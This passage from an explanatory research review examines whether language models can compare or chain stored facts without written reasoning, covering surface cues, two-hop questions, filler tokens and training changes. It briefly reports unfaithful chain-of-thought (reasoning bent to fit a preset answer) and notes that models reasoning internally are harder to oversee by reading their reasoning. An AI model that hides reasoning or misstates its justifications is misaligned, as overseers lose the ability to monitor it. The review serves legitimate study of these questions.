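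The researchers separated these influences with a balanced subset of the questions. For each question, they recorded whether each of the three cues pointed to the correct answer, and whether the model's own numbers did. These four yes-or-no properties give 16 combinations, and the researchers kept an equal number of questions for each. In this subset, popularity pointed to the correct answer half the time whatever the other three properties were, so any effect it had cannot come from them. For Llama 3 1B, balancing left only 90 of the 2,812 questions about elements.

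They then calculated a risk ratio for each property:

risk ratio = accuracy when the property points to the correct answer ÷ accuracy when it points to the wrong one.

A risk ratio of 1 means the property makes no difference. If a model is right 80% of the time when the correct name is in the position the model chooses more often, and 40% of the time when it is in the other position, the risk ratio for order is 2.

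Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3 1.7B. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The ratio for the model's own numbers rose with model size to about 1.5 in the largest models. It was lower than the ratio for order in most small and medium-sized models.

These ratios can't be used to rank the models, because they depend on the starting accuracy. An improvement of 20 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.5 if accuracy starts at 40%, but only 1.33 if it starts at 60%. The balancing controls only for the properties the researchers measured.

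#### Predicting a model's choice without its numbers

If a model relies on surface cues, those cues should predict its choices, including its mistakes. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that estimates the probability of one of two outcomes. The only inputs were which entity was more popular and which was more strongly associated with words for high values. The regression could also account for a constant preference for the first or second name. They fitted it separately for each model, attribute and wording, and tested it on choices not used in the fitting.

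This predictor correctly predicted between 59% and 70% of choices, averaged over the ten attributes. For the smallest models, it did better than a rule that the model would follow its own numbers. For the larger ones, the numbers predicted the choices better, although the cues remained competitive. The comparison slightly favours the cues, because the researchers fitted the predictor to each model's choices, while the rule based on the numbers needed no fitting. The cues predicted 59% of Llama 3 1B's choices and guessing would predict about half, so much of its behaviour remained unexplained.

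### When larger models use their numbers

To find out when models rely on their numbers, Lehmann and colleagues compared the choices that fitted only the numbers with those that fitted only the cues. They excluded choices that fitted both or neither.

When the larger models made choices that fitted the numbers, the two values tended to be far apart. The researchers measured this with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by their typical spread. For the gap between a model's own two numbers, d rose from about 0.04 in models with 1 billion weights to about 0.79 in those with 32 billion. When choices fitted the cues, the numbers tended to be less accurate or to vary more between wordings, and this pattern was also clearest in the largest models.

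Lehmann and colleagues interpret this to mean that larger models use their numbers when the numbers are reliable and rely on cues otherwise. This would explain how a large model can outperform a smaller one that has better numbers.

The same pattern could arise without any choice of strategy. Suppose a model adds up all the influences at once:

score = a × log(v₁/v₂) + b × log(n₁/n₂) + c

Here v₁ and v₂ are the stored values of the first and second entity, n₁ and n₂ are how often the training text mentions them, and c is a constant preference for the first name. The model picks the first entity if the score is positive. When the values are far apart, the first term outweighs the others, and when they are close, the cues determine the choice. If larger models simply have a larger a, they will seem to use their numbers selectively. The study can't distinguish this from a real change of strategy,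 because it describes models' answers without altering anything inside the models.

Experiments that shift numeric directions inside models show that stored values can influence a comparison, but Lehmann and colleagues did not use such methods. Their results cover only open models with at most 32 billion weights and prompts without worked examples. In preliminary tests, adding examples partly reduced the biases.

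### How the cues arise during training

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a sum like the one above to models' choices at many points during training. They used the true values instead of the models' own numbers, and counted mentions of each entity in the training text. They measured how much each term mattered by removing it and checking how much worse the sum predicted the models' choices.

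They studied four OLMo 2 models, whose developers have published the training data and intermediate versions. When asked which of two countries has the larger area, all four models at first favoured the country mentioned more often in the training text. They then favoured the country in a particular position in the question. The models with 1 and 7 billion weights stayed in this phase. The 13-billion model began to choose by area after about 1 trillion tokens of training, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. At the end of the main stage of pretraining, the four models were right 60.9%, 64.7%, 74.4% and 84.5% of the time, from smallest to largest.

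The 32-billion model favoured the more frequently mentioned name even when it had to pick the smaller of two things, where that name is usually wrong. At the earliest available point in its training, frequency was the main influence in eight of the nine comparisons where it had to pick the smaller value. This is evidence against treating the preference as an early sign of knowledge, which it could otherwise be, since large countries get more mentions. According to *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026), how often an entity appears in the training text also explains how popular a model judges it to be.

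#### What happens when the names change places

Chan and colleagues asked every question twice, once with the names in each order. A model that compares stored values should pick the same entity both times. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter model as percentages of pairs. They chose the first four rows because order had a strong effect there, and the last row as a contrast.

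| Comparison | Training tokens | Choice changes with the order | Correct in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's birth years | 84 billion | 72.6 | 19.5 | 7.9 |
| Films' box office takings | 1 trillion | 42.6 | 43.2 | 14.2 |
| Universities' founding years | 1 trillion | 35.0 | 34.6 | 30.4 |
| Universities' student numbers | 5 trillion | 37.5 | 53.2 | 9.3 |
| Countries' areas | 5 trillion | 12.8 | 78.1 | 9.1 |

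Even after training on 5 trillion tokens, the model changed its answer about student numbers for more than a third of pairs when the two names were swapped. For founding years, it picked the same university in both orders for most pairs, but it was wrong almost as often as it was right. A consistent choice can therefore come from a preference that has little to do with the attribute being compared.

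#### Changing the training text

The OLMo results show the order in which the influences appear but not what causes them. Chan and colleagues therefore trained small models with 163 million weights on about 1 billion tokens of ordinary text, replacing part of it with sentences that correctly compared two countries. When these sentences made up none of the text or 0.01% of it, the models ended up choosing by position. At 0.1%, about a million tokens, they went through the same three phases as the large models and began to choose by area. At 1%, they skipped the position phase.

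This supports the suggestion that web text contains too few comparisons for a small model to learn from. Memorised answers can't explain the whole result, because in a separate run the researchers left 20% of country pairs out of the comparison sentences, and the model learned to choose by area on those pairs too. But each country still appeared in comparisons with others, and the sentences had exactly the same form as the test questions, so this was an easier test than the biography experiments.

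The researchers also selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often. In the original text, a few countries account for a large share of the mentions. China appears 441 million times, for example, and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Training on the balanced text weakened the early preference for frequently mentioned countries, and the models learned to choose by area sooner. Selecting text this way also changes the topics it covers, so the effect may not come from frequency alone.

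These experiments do not show why the 7-billion-parameter model failed to learn the comparison. The researchers used true areas rather than the model's own figures, so they can't tell whether the model lacks the areas or has stored them but doesn't use them.

### Putting more than two things in order

A ranking based on stored values must be transitive. If a model picks the Nile over the Danube and the Danube over the Rhine, it should also pick the Nile over the Rhine. Three pairwise choices can come out in 2³ = 8 ways, and two of these form a circle in which each river beats one of the others. A model that chooses at random will therefore produce a circle a quarter of the time.

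A preference for the first name can also produce circular rankings. If the questions are "Nile or Danube?", "Danube or Rhine?" and "Rhine or Nile?", a model that always picks the first name ranks the Nile above the Danube, the Danube above the Rhine, and the Rhine above the Nile. A model that always picks the more famous river will never produce a circle, even though it ignores length. Answers based on comparing stored values must therefore be transitive, but transitivity isn't evidence that the model used the right values.

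Most research on this problem is about models that judge the quality of texts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines measures of how often such judgements form circles (A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A) and how far they depart from a consistent ranking. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier studies commonly found circles, especially with weaker models. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), chain of thought made judgements more accurate but produced more circles. These rates may not apply to stored facts, because a model cannot look up the quality of a text as a single number.

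Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested longer rankings by asking GPT-4.1 to sort lists of events it had dated correctly. The last column of the table is calculated from the Kendall's τ they report, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Events in the list | Lists in perfect order (%) | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 45 | 94 |
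| 10 | 10 | 94 |
| 20 | 0 | 94 |
| 50 | 0 | 91 |
| 100 | 0 | 83 |

As lists get longer, the share of perfect lists falls much faster than accuracy on pairs. A list of five events contains 10 pairs and a list of 20 contains 190, so even a small error rate per pair puts a mistake in nearly every long list. This mostly explains the results for up to 50 events, although accuracy on pairs also drops at 100. Wider gaps between events helped a little. When most events were at least 50 years apart, GPT-4.1 got 55% of five-event lists and 20% of ten-event lists completely right.

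A model can also produce a good ranking by reciting one it has memorised. GPT-4.1 ordered US presidents more accurately when it received the researchers' full list of 43 than when it received a random 20 of them. The full list omitted only Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whose terms were not consecutive, but the model added at least one of the two in 95% of trials with that list. It had probably recited the usual list of presidents instead of sorting the names it was given.

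### Does writing first make comparisons reliable?

In the biography experiments, writing down the facts first made comparisons almost perfect. Reasoning first also helped when Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman had models sort the presidents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort ordered every list correctly, while GPT-5 at minimal effort made errors much like those of GPT-4.1. In one example, Claude wrote out the presidents' terms in office before ordering them.

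Reasoning helped less in Lehmann and colleagues' study, which used smaller models and more obscure facts. They let three Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens before choosing. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by nearly as much but stayed well short of 100%. The effects of order, popularity and word association became negligible in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, but order still strongly affected the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

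The researchers read a sample of the reasoning to see why the choices still didn't always fit the numbers. Sometimes the model seemed to pick an answer first and then supply numbers to justify it. Sometimes it gave no reasoning, argued loosely, or ran out of tokens before answering. It also often gave different numbers than it had when asked for them directly.

Reasoning can lead a model to more accurate numbers than it gives when asked directly. Without reasoning, Qwen3 32B gave 120 km for the river Breg and 76 km for the Krka, which wrongly makes the Breg longer. In its reasoning, it put the Krka at about 70 km and the Breg at perhaps 30 km, and correctly chose the Breg as the shorter. The Krka is actually 73 km long and the Breg 49 km. The study counts this choice as inconsistent because it measures consistency against the numbers the model gave without reasoning. Some of the remaining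 inconsistency may therefore arise because reasoning can also improve recall.

#### When the reasoning changes to fit the answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested whether a model's reasoning stays consistent when the question is reversed. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They told 15 models to reason step by step and collected ten replies to each question.

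The researchers looked for pairs of questions where a model justified the same answer to both. They counted a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs.

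In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it responded that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

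Across the eight models with at least 30 such pairs, the models most often changed the facts they stated, such as giving a different release date for the same film. In the median model, 52% of the pairs showed only this pattern, while in 18% the model kept its facts but changed its argument. The changed facts might be failures of recall, because a new wording can bring up different facts. But Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the lean towards yes or no in the models' internal numbers before the reasoning began, which suggests that the answer sometimes influences which facts the model states.

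More reasoning did not always help. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, it contradicted itself slightly more often. It sometimes declined to answer for lack of information at the lower limit, and sometimes invented reasons for a yes or no at the higher one. The lowest contradiction rates are too small to interpret closely, because the researchers estimate that about 2% of their questions are still ambiguous.

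## How far can recent models use stored facts in a direct answer?

By late 2026, the best models can often combine stored facts in a direct answer. They are better at adding two stored numbers, which they can recall at the same time, than at following a chain in which each fact leads to the next. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the birth-month or luckiness tests on the newest models, so most of the evidence comes from two-hop questions. It has also become harder to check that a model answered without reasoning first.

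### What two-hop questions can show

To answer a two-hop question or classify a stored fact, a model must use something it has recalled but not written down. To answer "When was Barack's wife born?", it must first recall that his wife is Michelle, and to say whether Anya was born in an even month, it must first recall that she was born in October. A model that can never use a recalled fact without writing it down should fail at both tasks.

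The next step differs, however. The rule for even months has only twelve entries and is the same for everyone, so the model practices it on every training question. Michelle's birth year is a separate fact, which may have appeared only in texts about her. This may be why the biography models learned to classify the birth months of people who were not in the training questions, while Wang and colleagues' network never learned to use a held-out fact as the second step of a two-hop question.

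Comparing two stored facts is less like answering a two-hop question, because the model can recall each fact without the other. A model that fails at two-hop questions may therefore still be able to compare, and one that succeeds at them may be unable to, because comparing requires computing a result from both values.

### Invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models saw 693 such pairs of facts, with each fact in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs, training also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both directly and with a chain of thought. The researchers tested the models on the same question for the other 243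 pairs.

The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote the spouse's name first. But when they answered directly, they did no better than chance, and the two open models gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

One possible reason is that the model recalls the spouse too late in the forward pass to look up the city, as Biran and colleagues suggested for real facts. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training only Llama 3's lower layers on the marriages and only its middle layers on the birthplaces. This should have put the facts in the right order, but direct answers stayed close to chance. They also trained the model to represent the spouse's name partway through the network, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones. Layer order therefore can't be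 the whole explanation, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning.

They suggest instead that a model learns "Hay" in two separate roles, as the answer to a question about Russ and as the input in a question about Hay. The internal numbers that make it write "Hay" may not be the ones that bring up facts about Hay. Writing the name down solves this because the model then reads the name as input. Classification could have the same problem if the numbers that make a model write "October" are not the ones that its rule for even months can use.

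Direct answers did work in three other cases:

- **Both facts in the same training document.** Accuracy rose above zero. The model may have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing, though, so this is weak evidence that it combined the facts.
- **Both facts in the prompt.** Accuracy was again above zero, and here the model didn't need to find anything in its weights.
- **One invented fact and one real one.** The researchers taught Llama 3 facts such as an invented person's favourite programming language, then asked about the language's creator or release year. Across 17 sets of such facts, direct answers were right about 20% of the time.

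The third result is the strongest, because no text could have linked the invented person to the language's creator. The model knew only about 65% of the real facts. If it was right only when it knew both facts, it answered about 31% of those questions correctly.

The biography models learned both the facts and the rules from the researchers' data, so their task resembles the case of two invented facts. A commercial model that has just learned someone's birthday is closer to the mixed case because it already knows which months are even, so it might classify the birthday better than chance without practice. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their models easily worked out that an invented person in Paris speaks French but did worse with made-up links. However, Balesni and colleagues did not test classification, and they don't know why the mixed case works.

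### Real facts with the shortcuts removed

A correct answer to a two-hop question about real people may come from a shortcut. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer "United States" because her name often appears near that country's name. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test called SOCRATES to avoid this. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. They also dropped any question that a model could answer with the subject's name removed. In an earlier set of questions about celebrities, 85% would have failed the document check.

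The table gives the percentage of correct direct answers when the model knew both facts.

| Unstated bridge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| A year | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| All questions | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The overall scores are low mostly because 6,975 of the test's 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge, and only 166 have a country. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o answered 92.8% of all questions correctly, and the type of bridge made much less difference.

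Yang and colleagues suggest that models do well with countries because training text often mentions facts about countries together. In Mistral 7B, they could also read the bridge from the internal numbers more often when it was a country. El-Shangiti and colleagues found that stored birth years influence direct comparisons, although Yang and colleagues' results seem discouraging for questions about age, which depend on recalling a year without writing it down. A model may be able to tell that 1949 is earlier than 1960 without being able to use 1949 to find that year's Nobel laureate.

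Yang and colleagues left comparisons out of SOCRATES because a model can often guess the right answer when there are only two options. That is partly why so much of the recent evidence concerns two-hop questions.

These results describe models from 2024, but they establish that models were already combining stored facts in some cases. The full training text of OLMo 7B is public, so the researchers could confirm that the subject and answer had never appeared together in it. In 12 of the 110 cases in which the model knew both facts at some point, it first learned the two separate facts and later began to answer the two-hop question.

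### Longer chains in early 2026

By January 2026, the best models could directly answer many two-hop questions about unrelated facts. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right on a new set of questions that use one number to look up something else. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires the model to recall 86 and then radon. Other questions use a number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or an award winner by year. Longer versions add steps, such as recalling the state's motto.

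Several features of these questions make shortcuts unlikely. The facts in a chain have no natural connection, so few texts would mention them together. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The questions also avoid phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. Missing facts explain few of Claude Opus 4.5's errors. It answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first.

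A reply counted as correct only if it began with the final answer, though stock openings such as "Answer:" were allowed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question).

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, with filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
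| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop ones, so models have clearly improved since 2023. Newer models were not always better, though, as Opus 4 outscored the later Opus 4.5.

Gemini's scores suggest that it can rarely follow a chain past three hops. If it successfully uses a recalled fact in the next step 60% of the time, and a three-hop question requires this twice, it should get 0.6² = 36% of those questions right. It got 34%. By the same reasoning, it should get about 22% of four-hop questions right, but every model scored at or near chance on them. This would happen if a fourth recall usually came too late in the network, though the four-hop questions may also have been harder in other ways.

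The gap between models depends heavily on which facts are tested. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than Opus 4 on the main set, but on a set of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Gemini scored 53% and Opus 52%. Gemini's lead on the main set may come partly from how readily it recalls award winners.

Models can follow such chains much better when the facts are in the prompt. Given tables listing every fact it might need, and several copies of the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. As in the birthday test of GPT-4, the difficulty seems to be using facts that the model has to recall from its weights.

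### Adding two stored numbers

In the recent test most similar to a comparison, models must recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. The luckiness subtraction task also requires a calculation on two recalled values. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao set up a public forecasting question on whether models would be able to answer this example without a chain of thought by 2026. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered it correctly this way in all 128 attempts.

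On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when the prompt repeated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right with filler. By contrast, the small biography model scored about 1% when it subtracted luckiness scores directly.

A large model can therefore calculate exactly with two stored values in a direct answer, and evidently doesn't need practice on questions about those particular facts. However, the commercial models had an easier task in some ways. Their training included many sums, and ages and atomic numbers are already numbers, unlike college majors. The commercial models are also much larger, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters most.

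Both models did much worse when they had to use the sum to recall another fact. When asked which element has an atomic number equal to the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.0%. Both models can easily name an element when given its atomic number. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but the size of the drop supports the view that recalling facts in parallel is much easier than recalling them one after another.

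When Gemini had to add numbers from six stored facts, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, with a median total of 288. An approximate answer like this is often enough to tell which of two values is larger, but not by how much. A model could therefore become reliable at ranking values well before it became reliable at subtracting them, as happened with days of the month in the biography experiments.

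### Why filler helps recent models

Filler tokens carry no information about the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. But in December 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that filler raised Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition maths from 45% to 51%.

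Opus 4.5 still scored 51.1% when the prompt called the filler numbers distractors, and 50.4% when it did not explain them. This is evidence against the idea that the filler helped by changing how the model interpreted the prompt, for example by suggesting that the question was difficult.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a more likely explanation, which is that the model does useful computation while it processes the filler. The model can process information from the question at each filler token, then use the results at the token that produces the answer.

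Filler gives the model more positions to compute at but no extra layers, whereas a written hint enters again at the first layer. Filler should therefore help a model recall several facts at once or retry a failed recall, but it can't fully replace a hint when each fact depends on the previous one.

Repeating the question has a similar effect. When the prompt contained no worked examples, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on sums of two facts from 64.7% to 84.7%. By the time the model reads the later copies, the full question is already in its context.

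The effect of filler tokens varies by task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested this on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. With 500 filler tokens, the model's score on competition maths rose by 12.4 percentage points from 77.1%, but on a test of strategic reasoning with numbers, ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14.2 points.

### GPT-6 Astra and longer chains

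GPT-6 Astra appears to follow longer chains of facts than earlier models. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared it with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts he wrote, most of which required chaining facts. He told both models to give the answer as their first token, and sent each prompt at least 20 times. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

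Four of the prompts ask for the same element. Its atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of an inventor who has a city's airport named after him. These four prompts differ only in how they identify the city. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| How the prompt identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| As the national capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
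| The same, but calling the Danube the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but calling Ulm the city where Albert Einstein was born | 20 | 0 |

Even the shortest version requires Astra to recall the inventor, count the letters in his surname and name the element. Counting the letters means applying a rule to a recalled fact, which is close to classification. All four prompts have the same answer, so a habit of guessing that element can't explain why accuracy falls as the chain grows.

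Sending one prompt 20 times measures how consistently a model answers it, not how many such questions it can answer. Subramani describes the study, which used only 24 prompts, as unsystematic. He roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested answers without a chain of thought on 37 benchmarks, and Astra also did better than GPT-5.5 on most of them. On N-hop lookup, Astra scored 100%, even on chains of ten steps, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. The post doesn't specify whether the model had to recall these facts or could find them in the prompt. They were probably in the prompt, because earlier models were near chance on four-hop questions about stored facts but could follow chains well when the prompt included tables.

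The same post estimates that Astra can solve half of the problems that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate for Astra is fragile because the existing benchmarks were too easy for it, so the researchers added ten imaginary harder ones and assumed that it would score zero on them. Most of the real benchmarks also test calculation or puzzle-solving more than stored facts. But if the estimate is even roughly right, it breaks with the earlier pattern described in Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in which most progress since GPT-4 had come from written reasoning.

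Subramani suspects that Astra is a looped model, which would give it more than one chance to recall facts stored in its early layers. That would fit Biran and colleagues' finding that sending a recalled name back through earlier layers often corrected a wrong answer. But Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats the reports about Astra's architecture as rumours, so it's too early to attribute these results to looping.

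The question also matters for safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that people can oversee models by reading their reasoning, as long as the models have to write down complex reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is already harder to monitor than Sol.

The closest evidence on classification in a 2026 model is an anecdote from a reader who commented on *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The reader reported that GPT-5.5 made mistakes when counting down and replacing each multiple of 7 with another word. The numbers were below 100 and the model did not have to recall them from training, so the difficulty was applying the rule. Judging whether a month is even needs a much simpler rule, so GPT-5.5 might still do that well.

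### How to tell whether an answer was direct

All these results depend on the model answering without reasoning first, but models often reason even when asked not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 open models on maths and logic. Even when told not to show any working under any circumstances, the models wrote more than 16 tokens about a third of the time.

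When the researchers used their standard request for the final answer alone, 44% to 68% of these long answers included a real step towards the solution, depending on the benchmark. Some of the others only restated the question. The reasoning still made a large difference. On competition maths, the long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% when the researchers forced the same models to answer the same questions within a few words.

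They forced a direct answer by writing its opening words into the model's reply and stopping the model after 16 more tokens. Rewording the request barely changed accuracy on these forced answers. When they only requested a direct answer, accuracy rose and fell with how often the models wrote long replies. Of 20 earlier comparisons between direct answers and chain of thought, only four had restricted the direct answer in any way.

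Even with its reasoning mode switched off, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, wrote long replies to 79% of the questions that asked for the answer alone. These replies hid most of the benefit of a chain of thought on competition maths. A chain of thought seemed to raise the model's score by only 2.7 percentage points when the researchers had just asked for direct answers, but the gain was 16.0 points over answers they had forced it to give directly.

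A similar error could make a model seem able to compare stored facts when it can't. The small biography model ranked majors correctly 55.0% of the time when it answered directly and 99.6% of the time after writing a hint. If it wrote a hint for a third of the questions and an evaluator counted all its answers as direct, its accuracy would appear to be

(2/3 × 55.0) + (1/3 × 99.6) ≈ 69.9%.

Even a limit of 16 tokens is too high for testing stored facts, because a model can reply "October, so yes", which states the recalled fact before the answer. Ariel and colleagues found a reasoning step in at most 1% of short answers, but their questions usually needed more working than this example. A test of stored facts should accept a reply only if it starts with the answer, as the January 2026 test did.

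Writing the start of a model's reply to force an answer can also make the model look worse than it is, because some models respond oddly when someone else has begun their reply. Evaluators have few good options for the newest systems. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so an evaluator has to ask for a direct answer or write the beginning of one.

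Gemini 3 Pro already had this restriction in the January test. The prompts gave it 20 worked examples and the beginning of a reply, and any answer with visible reasoning counted as wrong. The service running the model might still have hidden some reasoning. But Gemini scored near chance on four-hop questions, which makes hidden reasoning less likely, since Opus 4.5 could answer almost all the questions when allowed to reason.

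To make sure Astra answered without reasoning first, Subramani relied on an instruction and on OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens, which was zero for all 540 replies. People outside OpenAI can't check that count directly. But Astra often failed on the longest chains and never solved a cipher puzzle that takes many steps, as one would expect if it did no hidden reasoning.

Evaluators who ask only for a direct answer are therefore likely to underestimate how much a model still depends on writing things down. In the better-controlled evidence from January 2026, the gap between answering directly and reasoning first is fairly small for sums of two well-known facts, where direct answers were right more than 85% of the time. It is still large for three-hop questions, where Gemini scored 34% answering directly and a model that could reason scored over 95%. Astra has probably narrowed the gap further,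 but we don't know how much remains because Subramani did not report Astra's score on the same prompts with reasoning.

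## Which changes to training or architecture narrow the gap?

Researchers have narrowed the gap by changing the training text, for example by adding more questions, putting easy ones first, and stating conclusions that the original text only implied. They have also changed the network, mainly by applying the same layers several times before the model answers. These changes work well on chains of facts and on arithmetic puzzles, but nobody seems to have tried these looped networks on the task the biography models did worst on, comparing two people's majors.

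### More questions, in a better order

The simplest way to narrow the gap is to train on more questions of the kind the model will have to answer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how many such questions a small model needs. They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that the model had to answer immediately by chaining two, three or four of these facts.

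Their larger dataset had 500 people in five groups of 100. Twenty relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", linked each person to random people in the next group. Starting from the first group, there are 100 × 20² = 40,000 possible two-hop questions, and each further hop multiplies the number by 20. The table gives the percentage of new questions answered correctly, where a random guess is right 1% of the time. A dash means there are too few possible questions.

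| Hops | Possible questions | 20,000 training questions | 200,000 training questions | 2 million training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 99.9 | – | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 2.5 | 94.6 | – |
| 4 | 16 million | 2.0 | 3.7 | 100 |

Each extra hop raised the number of training questions needed about tenfold. The model got every new four-hop question right after training on an eighth of the possible ones, so it was not just memorising answers.

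The number of training questions needed grows exponentially mainly because relations can be combined in many ways. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four-hop chains. Comparing two majors always uses the same relation, so this exponential growth should not apply.

Longer chains also use more layers. Using a method like causal tracing, the researchers found that the first intermediate person mattered mostly in the first layer, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later ones higher up. They also proved that, for some sets of relations, a network needs at least

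L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where k is the number of hops, p the number of bits in each internal number, d the width of the network and H its number of attention heads. The proof assumes that attention does not depend on the person in the question. For a network of this size (d = 768, H = 12) with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula would allow a single layer to handle every chain in the experiment. It describes how the requirement grows, but the measurements are better evidence that real networks need the extra layers.

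A curriculum cut the number of four-hop questions the model needed from 2 million to 100,000, not counting the easier ones. The model first practised two-hop questions, then two- and three-hop questions together, and finally two-, three- and four-hop questions. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start, with the same number of training steps, left the requirement at 2 million. Yao and colleagues found that the early stages build the first lookups in the lower layers, and the later stages add to them.

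This training teaches a general skill, since the model could combine facts in ways it had not practised. But unlike the biography experiments, this one held no facts out of the training questions, so it doesn't show whether the skill extends to facts the model has seen only in plain statements.

### Writing the conclusions into the training text

Models often draw conclusions more easily from facts in the prompt than from facts they learned in fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two using Gemini 1.5 Flash. One of their datasets contained 100 invented comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". It did better with the whole dataset in its prompt than after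 fine-tuning on it.

The difference was larger for the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*. The model had to match a description to the right name, which it had seen only before the description, never after it. It was almost always right when the facts were in the prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero because it always chose names that had followed a description in training.

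Because the model did well when prompted, Lampinen and colleagues gave it the training text, asked it to write down what the text implied, and added the results to the fine-tuning set. One prompt asked for rephrasings and reversals of single sentences, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". Another supplied all the documents and asked for conclusions that linked them. Fine-tuning on the expanded data brought accuracy on the celebrities close to that of the prompted model.

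The method also helped with a larger set of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The fine-tuned model got better at reversals and at combining two facts, in many cases outperforming the prompted model. Categories for which the training text gave only one fact remained difficult.

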